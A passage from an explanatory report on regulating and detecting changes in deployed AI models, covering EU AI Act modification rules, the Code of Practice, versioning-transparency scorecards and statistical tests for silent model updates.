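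To treat a new model as similarly safe or safer, a provider must compare it with a reference model whose risks the provider has reason to consider acceptable. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The chapter requires a safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison.

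A reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication qualifies without it, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model can therefore be exempt on the basis of an older one that nobody has assessed under the Code. The comparison also shows only that the models perform similarly on the tests someone chose to run. If a user later finds a dangerous ability in the reference model, that model can lose its status, and the provider then has six months to find another reference or do all the work it skipped.

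### Five changes under every trigger

The table applies the rules to five changes, assuming that the initial conformity assessment did not plan for any of them. The provider of the high-risk tool or of the model makes each change, except under the one-third test, which applies when another firm makes it.

| Trigger | New system prompt | New tool | Ten times the computing power at use | Fine-tune with 1% of training compute | Technique found by users, no change |
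|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system: new conformity assessment | If it affects compliance or purpose | If it affects compliance or purpose, which is more likely here | If it affects compliance or purpose | If it affects compliance or purpose, whatever the compute | No |
| High-risk system: updated technical file | Yes, if the change is relevant | Yes | Yes, if the change is relevant | Yes | If it reveals a risk or a wrong entry |
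| Ordinary general-purpose model: updated documentation | Only if an entry becomes wrong | Only if an entry becomes wrong | Only if an entry becomes wrong | Yes, for the new training data | No entry fits, but the duty to explain capabilities remains |
| One-third test: modifier becomes a provider | No | No | No | No, unless a fallback figure applies and the fine-tune exceeds it | No |
| Systemic risk: lighter evaluation (Measure 1.2) | Only if the provider chose such a trigger point | Suggested trigger point | Suggested trigger point | Suggested trigger point | Only when a scheduled test or monitoring picks it up |
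| Systemic risk: early Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | If it materially undermines the Framework | If it materially undermines the Framework | If it materially undermines the Framework | If it materially undermines the Framework | If it materially undermines the Framework |
| Systemic risk: updated Model Report (Measure 7.6) | If it materially undermines the justification | Same test, and new tools are a listed example | Same test, and more inference compute is a listed example | Same test, and further training is a listed example | Same test, under the example of an inaccurate assessment |

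The Model Report must contain the system prompt, so that part of the report goes out of date as soon as the provider changes the prompt. Under Measure 7.6, the provider need not correct it until the next regular update unless the new prompt undermines the safety case.

Running an ordinary model with ten times the computing power does not change its documentation. For a model with systemic risk, the deadline for updating the file depends on who decides to use more computing power. If the provider raises the default thinking time, it has made a deliberate change and must finish any necessary update beforehand. If customers pay for longer runs, the provider has changed nothing and the looser "reasonable" deadline applies, even though the gain in ability may be the same.

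Even if the provider records the fine-tune faithfully, the entry for training compute might not change. The Code's form gives compute to two significant figures, so a model trained with 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP would have the same entry after a fine-tune that added 1% more. The provider would have to update the description of the training data, but readers would not learn from it what the model can now do.

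The technique found by users is the only one of the five that can never require a new conformity assessment, because Article 3(23) applies only when the system changes. The provider must still correct the files.

Much of the table depends on words such as "materially", "relevant" and "reasonable", and the provider is the first to apply them. Measure 10.1 of the Code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their assessment of systemic risk, so the AI Office could ask why a provider decided that a new tool did not matter. The definition of substantial modification does not require providers to record a decision that a change was too small to count.

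The rules also leave a gap around experiments on the public. Providers often route a random selection of users to a new version to compare it with the old one, offer private previews to selected customers, or put unreleased models on public comparison sites. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". CERRE notes that high-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, while ordinary systems and general-purpose models seem to have none. It is therefore uncertain whether a changed model that reaches 1% of users in an experiment is already on the market. If it is, any required update to the Model Report is already late.

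### Planning for changes in advance

US medical-device regulation handles repeated updates through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again.

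EU law allows something similar through its exemption for pre-determined changes. A regulator examines the American plan before the device goes on sale, but under EU law the provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own system, and therefore its own plan.

For the recruitment tool, a plan could cover the move to each new version of the underlying model. Before switching, the company would repeat the paired test on 200 cover letters, and it would cancel the switch if the dyslexic version ranked lower in 115 or more pairs. A tool that treats both versions alike would fail this check by chance about one time in fifty. The company can set the limit before it has a new model that it is eager to use, and an inspector can later check whether the company kept to it.

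Such a plan suits changes that the provider can name, because it ties each change to a particular test. When users discover a new technique, no change occurs that would trigger a test. When a new model arrives with an ability that nobody expected, the plan covers the change but has no test for that ability. The new version could pass the dyslexia check and still infer from a gap in a CV that an applicant has been seriously ill. A plan can also have testers search freely for unexpected capabilities at every model switch, but nobody can write an acceptance limit for a result they cannot describe.

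A plan may also fail to cover an update's effects on connected systems. CERRE describes a hospital in which four AI systems from different vendors pass outputs to one another. One estimates the risk of surgery, and its provider recalibrates it on newer patient data under a pre-declared change control plan, which improves its estimates for elderly patients. However, a second system uses the risk score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. Both may now receive scores outside the range on which their makers validated them. The update is probably not a substantial modification of the first system, and nobody has changed the others, yet patients may be less safe. A recruitment tool that takes its answers from a regularly updated language model could have the same problem.

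### A proposal to replace "material" change

Abraham and Bucknall argue that existing rules rely on terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" but rarely connect them to a measurable effect on behaviour. The Commission's one-third figure is a number, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out system prompts, filters and routing. In August 2026 they proposed three triggers, with a duty attached to each:

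| Trigger | When it applies | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A change moves scores on a set of benchmarks by more than a fixed amount, significantly alters which requests the model refuses, or introduces a dangerous capability that was absent before | Evaluate the model again in full, and possibly reconsider who counts as its provider |
| Drift | The model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move further from earlier answers than a calibrated limit allows | Update the documentation |
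| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, inference budget or tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger differs most from current EU law. The proposal would require a provider that adds a web browser to disclose it, whereas Measure 7.6 first has the provider decide whether the browser undermines its safety case. A regulator with access to the provider's systems could check whether the provider had disclosed the browser without settling what "material" means. A log of such disclosures would also help outsiders interpret a change in the system's behaviour, because they could see whether the provider had altered anything around the same time.

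Three of the five changes in the earlier table, the prompt, the tool and the computing power, would set off the component trigger at once. A 1% fine-tune would not, because weights are not among the listed components, but it would count if its effects exceeded the limits for capability or drift. The proposal is less suited to the fifth change, a technique found by users. Both the capability and component triggers begin with a change to the system, and the drift trigger depends on answers to fixed prompts, which stay the same if the model has not changed. Abraham and Bucknall wanted providers to disclose changes they already know about, and the proposal is stronger than the EU rules for that purpose. It would not replace the wording in Measure 7.6 about inaccurate assessments.

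Abraham and Bucknall raise several doubts about their own proposal. Their numerical thresholds only illustrate how the system might work, and somebody would still have to decide which behaviours matter and how much drift is acceptable. A provider could also tune its model to keep its answers stable on the reference prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Rotating the tests, or letting approved outsiders run secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The proposal also suits hosted models best, because their providers control what users receive, whereas other firms can substantially alter an open-weight model after its release.

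### The case for flexibility

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to stricter triggers because of the cost of compliance, greater exposure to audits, and the loss of freedom to make unannounced updates. Commercial AI systems change often, and if every revised instruction required a fresh assessment, providers might make fewer improvements or combine many changes into one large release. Combining changes would make it harder to tell which one had caused a new behaviour.

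The European Commission makes a related argument for the high one-third threshold, saying it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. A small company that adapts a model for veterinary clinics would have little useful to say about how the original model was trained. CERRE, whose research programme has Apple and Microsoft among its supporters, warns that a low threshold for changes of purpose could turn many ordinary users of chat assistants into providers of high-risk systems. It supports numerical limits where they are feasible, but not if they favour one technology over another. It also warns that too broad an exemption for testing would make the Act less effective.

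Safety is also a reason for flexibility. A provider that learns users have found a way around a filter should be able to repair the filter the same day. The existing rules seem to allow this, since a repair that lowers the risk does not undermine the Model Report's justification, and the Blue Guide treats software repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

These objections are much stronger against repeating a full evaluation than against keeping a log. The Code suggests at least 20 business days per evaluation for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, so a provider that had to repeat one after every new system prompt could hardly update its product. A dated entry recording a change to the system prompt takes little effort, and the provider can write it after the change has gone live. Abraham and Bucknall also point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices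 already have formal rules on disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they do not claim that AI poses identical risks. Providers may still worry that a public log would show competitors how their products work or help attackers find weak filters. They could address much of that concern by giving the details to the regulator and publishing only the date and type of each change.

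## Linking a published evaluation to the model being served

Even if a provider corrects its file after every change, readers may not know which version each entry describes. For example, customers could not tell from the name Claude Mythos Preview which checkpoint a published result described. The EU's documentation for general-purpose models does not help them, because one set covers every version of a model and the public does not receive it.

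### Family names, aliases and snapshots

A family name, such as GPT-5, may cover several models and many versions of each. An alias is a name that software uses to request a model, and the provider can redirect it to a newer version at any time. A snapshot identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, always refers to one fixed version.

The company that makes the recruitment tool has to choose between a snapshot identifier and an alias. With a snapshot identifier, the tool keeps the same model until the provider retires that model. With an alias, the tool gets model improvements without code changes, but the test results the company has filed may stop applying without the company noticing.

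Customers can't always tell from a model's identifier whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Abraham and Bucknall, each of Anthropic's identifiers refers to a fixed snapshot, although they have carried no date since the Claude 4.6 generation. But the same paper also lists claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias. Other companies describe their aliases openly. Google's documentation for Vertex AI, its cloud service for models, states that the auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable model. Groq, a hosting service, automatically sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

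Developers sometimes try to keep a model's behaviour constant by setting its "temperature" to zero or supplying a seed, which reduces the randomness in its answers, but these settings help only while the model snapshot stays the same.

### Scoring nine providers

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much of this an outsider can check. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, an interface for other software. The 29 questions for these companies cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbots and APIs, the retirement of old models, the link between safety evaluations and versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. They also scored seven hosting services, which run models from several developers, on four separate questions.

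One rater scored each provider using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the source and relevant passage for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported the scores. If every provider scored zero on a question, they searched documentation, archived pages and software references for counterexamples before accepting the result.

The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere, with 22, comes first by percentage because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The totals are less informative than the answers to particular questions:

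| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| A version or date in the model's identifier | 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Comparisons of safety between successive versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can keep using | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
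| A way to trace a served model back to its evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy for a particular version | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but outsiders cannot connect those results to the model that answers their requests. The partial credit went to Anthropic, which states in its Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the most a model might do, but it doesn't describe the version customers receive.

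Even a customer who knows the snapshot's name has to trust the provider. An API returns the model's name with each answer, but the provider supplies that name. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the served model's weights, system prompt and filters match those in the evaluation.

The Scorecard is a preprint by two people, and nobody has measured how closely a second rater would agree with the first. In the text, four of the nine providers describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but the score for that question is three of nine. This small discrepancy does not affect the zeros in the table, which are the main finding. Meta's low score needs more caution because its API was in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study. The rater therefore marked some answers as unknown, which probably lowered Meta's percentage because it is still out of 37.

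A company with a low score has published little, but it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. A provider might have perfect internal records of which snapshot it tested, and the AI Office could ask for them. The recruitment tool's maker could do so only if its contract allowed it.

### Tracing GPT-5 to its system card

OpenAI's GPT-5 is among the best-documented models on the Scorecard. Its system card has about forty pages, with safety scores for several variants in each category of harmful content. Suppose the recruitment company uses GPT-5 and wants to cite those scores in its own file. From Abraham and Bucknall's account, it would get this far:

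1. It looks up which systems OpenAI tested and finds the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. These are family-level names for models that OpenAI can go on changing.
2. It looks up what the API offers and finds dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI does not specify in the card which snapshot produced which scores.
3. It looks for the content policy in force during the tests. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so the company cannot match a revision of the policy to a snapshot.
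4. It considers repeating the tests itself, and finds that OpenAI's terms restrict benchmarking for competing systems.

The company could reasonably guess that a snapshot from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, is the one in the card, but it would have to guess again for each later snapshot. For its own file, it would do better to test the snapshot it uses and record the snapshot's identifier beside the results.

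### One name, ten releases

A provider can change a model while keeping its name. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months, or about one every two months. A company that tested its tool once at the start and kept calling deepseek-chat would have had an out-of-date test report for most of that time.

DeepSeek recorded these changes in its public changelog, so customers who read it could follow them. However, someone who found a score for "deepseek-chat" in an undated article could not know which model had produced it. DeepSeek (2026) announced in April that the name would stop working on 24 July, and that until then it would point to V4-Flash, one of the company's new models.

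DeepSeek later released a new version of V4-Flash, labelled 0731, with the same architecture and size as the preview. It changed only the post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. DeepSeek upgraded the API but not the models in its app and on its website, so the results of testing the chatbot would not have applied to the model that API customers were using.

DeepSeek told its users about this difference, but most companies leave such differences unclear. Of the seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot, none disclose which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog. A national authority that saw a chatbot infer dyslexia from a letter could not assume that a recruitment tool built on the same company's API could do the same.

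Changelogs only partly fill the gap, although eight of the nine providers publish one. They usually cover new models and prices in some detail, but only two flag changes that affect safety, such as new refusal behaviour, and only two are machine-readable. The recruitment company would therefore have to assign someone to read the log, and might still not find out that the model had become more willing to comment on people's health.

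### The same model on different hosts

A firm can access a model through a hosting service, which may run it differently than the developer does. Abraham and Bucknall found differences in filters, numerical precision and retirement dates.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. An OpenAI customer may therefore get an answer from GPT-5 that an Azure customer using the same model does not. A safety evaluation run on one service could overstate or understate the risk on the other.

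Hosts can reduce a model's precision by rounding its weights to fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and may alter its answers. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that publishes the precision of each model. It serves gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a four-bit format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Abraham and Bucknall point to Together AI as proof that hosts can publish this information. They did not measure how much the answers differ between hosts, so the differences in set-up they found may or may not affect capability.

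Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 in September 2025, but Bedrock served it until August 2026. During such periods, people can still discover new capabilities in a model that its developer no longer sells, and the developer may have little reason to revise the model's documentation.

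### What a hash can prove

A content hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, so a developer could publish the hash of a closed model in its system card.

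Replicate, one of the hosting services, identifies each version by its content hash and keeps old versions available. A tester can record the hash, run an evaluation, and request the same version a year later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host. Since Replicate already provides the technical means, they conclude that the link between evaluations and served models is missing because of what companies choose to expose.

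That conclusion is convincing for hosts that serve one fixed file per model name. A provider that routes each request to one of several models would need to report a hash with every answer, and the customer would have to trust it. Customers of a hosted service cannot calculate the hash because they never hold the file. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate its hash, and an auditor with access to a provider's servers could do the same for a closed model.

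A hash also proves less than people may assume:

| Claim about the served model | Does a matching hash support it? |
|---|---|
| It has the weights that the developer evaluated | Yes, if the hash covers the weights and the host really runs that file |
| It runs at the same numerical precision | Only if the host does not convert the weights after loading them |
| It has the same system prompt and filters | Only if the hash covers those too |
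| It has the same tools and computing budget | Not from a hash of the weights |
| It can do only what the evaluation found | No |

The middle rows matter especially for consumer products. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) describes the company's app as a combination of web search, file input, web page reading, voice interaction and safety functions working with the model. A hash of the weights would identify only the model.

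The last row matters most for emergent capabilities. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the scaffolds differed, and a hash of the weights would have been the same in both tests.

The hash is still useful when somebody discovers a capability late. Suppose a recruiter notices in June that the tool is inferring dyslexia, and the model's hash has not changed since its launch in January. The company then knows that its supplier has not altered the weights, and can check whether the prompt or filters changed or whether the model had the ability all along. The answer also affects the company's legal duties, because only a change to the system can require a new conformity assessment.

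A different hash does not prove that the model behaves differently. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash but should not change the answers. Detecting a change in behaviour requires comparing the answers, and researchers have developed statistical tests for this.

### Contracts that may restrict testing

Outsiders who cannot trace a model to its evaluation could run their own, but Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service at six of the nine providers may prevent this. Cohere's terms rule out using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict customers from using their services to develop competing products, a restriction that Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Together AI, one of the hosts, also explicitly bans benchmarking.

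The figure "six of nine" therefore combines one explicit ban with five interpretations of broader clauses. A provider has an obvious interest in stopping rivals from using its model to build their own, but an academic who tests a model for bias is not doing that. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind in July 2025, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among the concerns. Those companies are competitors, however, and Abraham and Bucknall cite no case of a provider using such a clause against an academic or a public auditor. A cautious university lawyer might still advise against the test.

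Cohere is an especially clear example of the problem. It has the highest percentage on the Scorecard and the most explicit ban of the nine, so its customers can learn a lot about its models but may not be free to check what they learn.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. They suggest that researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set time. The last two conditions would need careful drafting. The recruitment company has a commercial purpose, but it must also test its tool for discrimination to meet the high-risk rules. The company would be wise to have its right to run and file such tests written into its agreement with the model's supplier.

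### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an annual index that scores AI companies on what they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the inputs to a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use after release. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leads, also helped write the EU's Code of Practice.

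The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the three years of the index, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators and kept only nine unchanged, some of the revised ones were stricter, and four of the companies were new to the index. Better signs of a real decline are that seven of the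 nine companies in both editions scored lower, and that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Google was significantly late with its model card for Gemini 2.5, and that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

Companies disclosed much more about releasing their models than about what happened afterwards. They averaged 69% on the indicators for release, compared with 43% for monitoring after deployment, 29% for the model's impact and 25% for usage data. The monitoring indicators include public rewards for finding flaws, a process for outsiders to report them, and disclosure of incidents, all of which could reveal an unexpected capability. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on the monitoring indicators.

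All 13 companies were credited with publishing a changelog, but six of them (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) had no public versioning protocol, so customers may struggle to tell which version an entry refers to or whether they are using the right one. Twelve of the 13 published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Outside testers could not rerun the other ten companies' evaluations exactly, even with the right snapshot.

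Eight companies appear in both studies. Wan and colleagues report two different scores each for Anthropic and Meta, and the table uses the scores consistent with their year-on-year comparisons.

| Company | Silent Updates Scorecard | Transparency Index, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62.2% | 35 |
| Anthropic | 54.1% | 46 |
| Google | 48.6% | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 40.5% | 32 |
| Mistral | 40.5% | 18 |
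| xAI | 40.5% | 14 |
| AI21 Labs | 34.3% | 66 |
| Meta | 21.6% | 31 |

AI21 Labs has the best index score of the eight and the second-worst on the Scorecard, while OpenAI leads the Scorecard and scores below average on the index. This is mainly because a third of the index covers inputs, about which AI21 Labs disclosed a lot and OpenAI almost nothing. A customer who chose AI21 Labs for its openness would learn far more about where the training data came from, but might find it harder to tell which version they were using.

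A company can become less open about model versions from one year to the next. In 2024, Amazon told researchers that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. A year later, it reported that it does not publish a versioning protocol for their successors, the Nova models, although its Bedrock service assigns each model a lifecycle stage.

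## Methods for detecting capability changes in deployed models

Version names and changelogs leave out much of what changes in a model, so changes in its capabilities have to be measured. Customers can compare a model's answers from one week to the next. Testers can repeat a benchmark, or search again for abilities with better prompts and tools. Only the provider can study how people use the model on its own service. EU law requires some providers to monitor their products after release but largely lets them choose among these methods.

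### What the law requires of monitoring

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 72 of the AI Act will require the company behind the recruitment tool to run a post-market monitoring system for as long as the tool is in use. The system must be proportionate to the technology and its risks and let the company judge whether the tool still complies with the Act. The article doesn't specify a method, frequency or number of tests, so one company might collect complaints from recruiters while another repeats its paired test on cover letters every month, and both could claim to comply. The article also exempts sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities, so the maker of a tool for the police may learn little about how it performs in use.

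Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more specific, although it covers only models with systemic risk whose providers have signed. Signatories must gather information about a model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances and effects, and use it to decide whether the Model Report needs an update. They must consider eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, public leaderboards, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searches of forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model. A provider that builds its own products on the model must also monitor it in those products.

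Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning where it is available. Providers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. For the evaluators a provider selects, this promise largely removes the worry that testing might breach the terms of service. Providers normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But the access duty does not apply to any systemic risk on which the model counts as similarly safe or safer, and the Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate.

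Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They think this may work for conventional AI but not for agents that act and adapt on their own. They also think intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise such agents. The Act's monitoring duties rely less on this assumption than the rest of the Act, but their value depends on whether providers choose methods that can detect capability changes.

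### Comparing a model's answers over time

Customers of a hosted model cannot inspect its weights, but they can ask it the same questions again. The answers will vary even if the model has not changed, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Customers therefore need a statistical test that can distinguish a real change in the model from this ordinary variation.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one for this purpose. It compares a service with a reference that the tester trusts, which can be a downloaded copy of an open-weight model or the same service at an earlier date. The test has four steps:

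1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts typical of the task, and collect about ten answers to each from both the reference and the service.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they match, token by token or character by character.
3. Calculate D = (average agreement between two reference answers) + (average agreement between two service answers) − 2 × (average agreement between a reference answer and a service answer).
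4. Put all the answers together, divide them at random into two groups, and calculate D again. Repeat this many times. If the real D is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled values, conclude that the service differs from the reference.

D estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. If two reference answers agree at 40% of positions on average, two service answers at 44%, and one answer from each at 30%, then D is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.24. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the three averages would be roughly equal and D would be close to zero.

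In simulations, Gao and her co-authors found that the test detected quantized models (those with rounded weights) and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time across cases. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest rounding, from 32 bits per number to 16. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester therefore does not need to know what a model has been trained on to detect the training.

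The researchers then tested 31 endpoints, each a model on a particular host, for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of the 31 differed from the weights Meta had published, even though the researchers accepted either of two common precisions as a match. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. For one of its models, the distance from Meta's weights was about as large as the distance between that model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say they did not share the results with Together AI before publication.

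Each audit cost less than a dollar, but repeating such a test every hour for a year would cost about $146 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the source of that estimate, describes a method that would cost $0.14. Before a model chooses a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these log probabilities. They vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the test averages each token's value over many requests and compares the averages from two periods.

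Chauvin and his co-authors tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models, with alterations ranging from severe damage to a single step of fine-tuning. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, a 100-question algebra benchmark 0.878, and the test by Gao and her co-authors 0.670. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap, so the main advantage over the benchmark is price, since running the benchmark every hour would cost $332 a year. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes a model far less than ordinary fine-tuning.

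They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Of these changes, 34 were to open-weight models, although about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly serve such models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. One change, at the host Chutes, was probably superficial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

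Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for them by using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On a border input, it alternates between the two, and even a small change to the weights will usually break the tie. The tester proceeds as follows:

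1. Send many short random inputs three times each, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and sample each 50 times as a reference.
3. Later, sample each input three more times and compare the mix of tokens with the reference.

Three samples are too few to be reliable for a single input. If two tokens are equally likely, three draws will all give the same token a quarter of the time, which would look as if one token had become more likely than the other. The researchers therefore averaged over the five inputs. When they monitored live services, they counted a change only if the shift lasted at least four days.

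On the altered open models, this method scored 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best existing method that also used only the text of the answers cost $67 a year to come close to that score. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 live endpoints they searched. They checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one, a redirect from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

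The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and detection rules, and the later one deliberately chose cheap endpoints, so neither figure is a good estimate for the most expensive models. Many of those models also have hidden reasoning. The search for border inputs failed on two endpoints with hidden reasoning because the researchers could not see the first token the model had written.

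Firms that resell access to other companies' models can substitute a cheaper one. To check for this, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to choose from lists of items such as numbers, letters or colours. Models have distinct preferences even when they are supposed to choose at random. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, reliably distinguished most pairs among 16 models. The method can also estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to a substitute. But changed settings sometimes caused false positives, and a dishonest reseller that recognised the questions could send only those to the real model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test by Gao and her co-authors to resellers and warns that a pass does not certify honest service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

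| Test | What the tester sends | What the tester needs | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers, Gao and colleagues | 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each | Full answers and a trusted reference | Under $1 per audit | 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's weights |
| Log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues | The letter "x" | Log probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year, hourly | 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in over four months |
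| Border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues | Five short inputs, three times each | The first token of the answer | $2.20 a year, hourly | 8 of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days |
| Choices from a list, Miao and colleagues | Five questions, 50 times each | The chosen items and a trusted reference | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | High detection rates in trials with 16 models |

These tests can show that something has changed, but not whether the model has become better or worse at anything. Gao et al. compared D with the difference in scores on a programming benchmark and found only a moderate link (R² = 0.392). Chauvin et al. note that their log-probability test cannot distinguish a new model from a change of server software. The tests can also miss changes, since a filter that acts only on questions about health may not alter the reply to "x".

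A small test is still a good way to decide when to run a larger one. The recruitment company could run a small test on its model every day, and repeat its paired test on 200 cover letters whenever the small test detects a change. Providers could do the same. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, although they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. But tests of this kind won't detect a capability that appears when a recruiter finds a better prompt, because the model's answers to the old prompts stay the same.

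### Repeating a benchmark

Testers can measure changes in performance directly by repeating a benchmark at intervals, at least for the tasks it contains. In the best-known example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the study, they asked each model whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. GPT-4 answered 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June. The general press reported the drop in articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

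Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime, so a model that couldn't identify primes would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite". In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they reported testing the models on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and almost always "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were "equally awful" and that the models had changed their default answers without losing an ability.

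Chen and his co-authors then revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites, so that a model with a fixed answer would score 50%:

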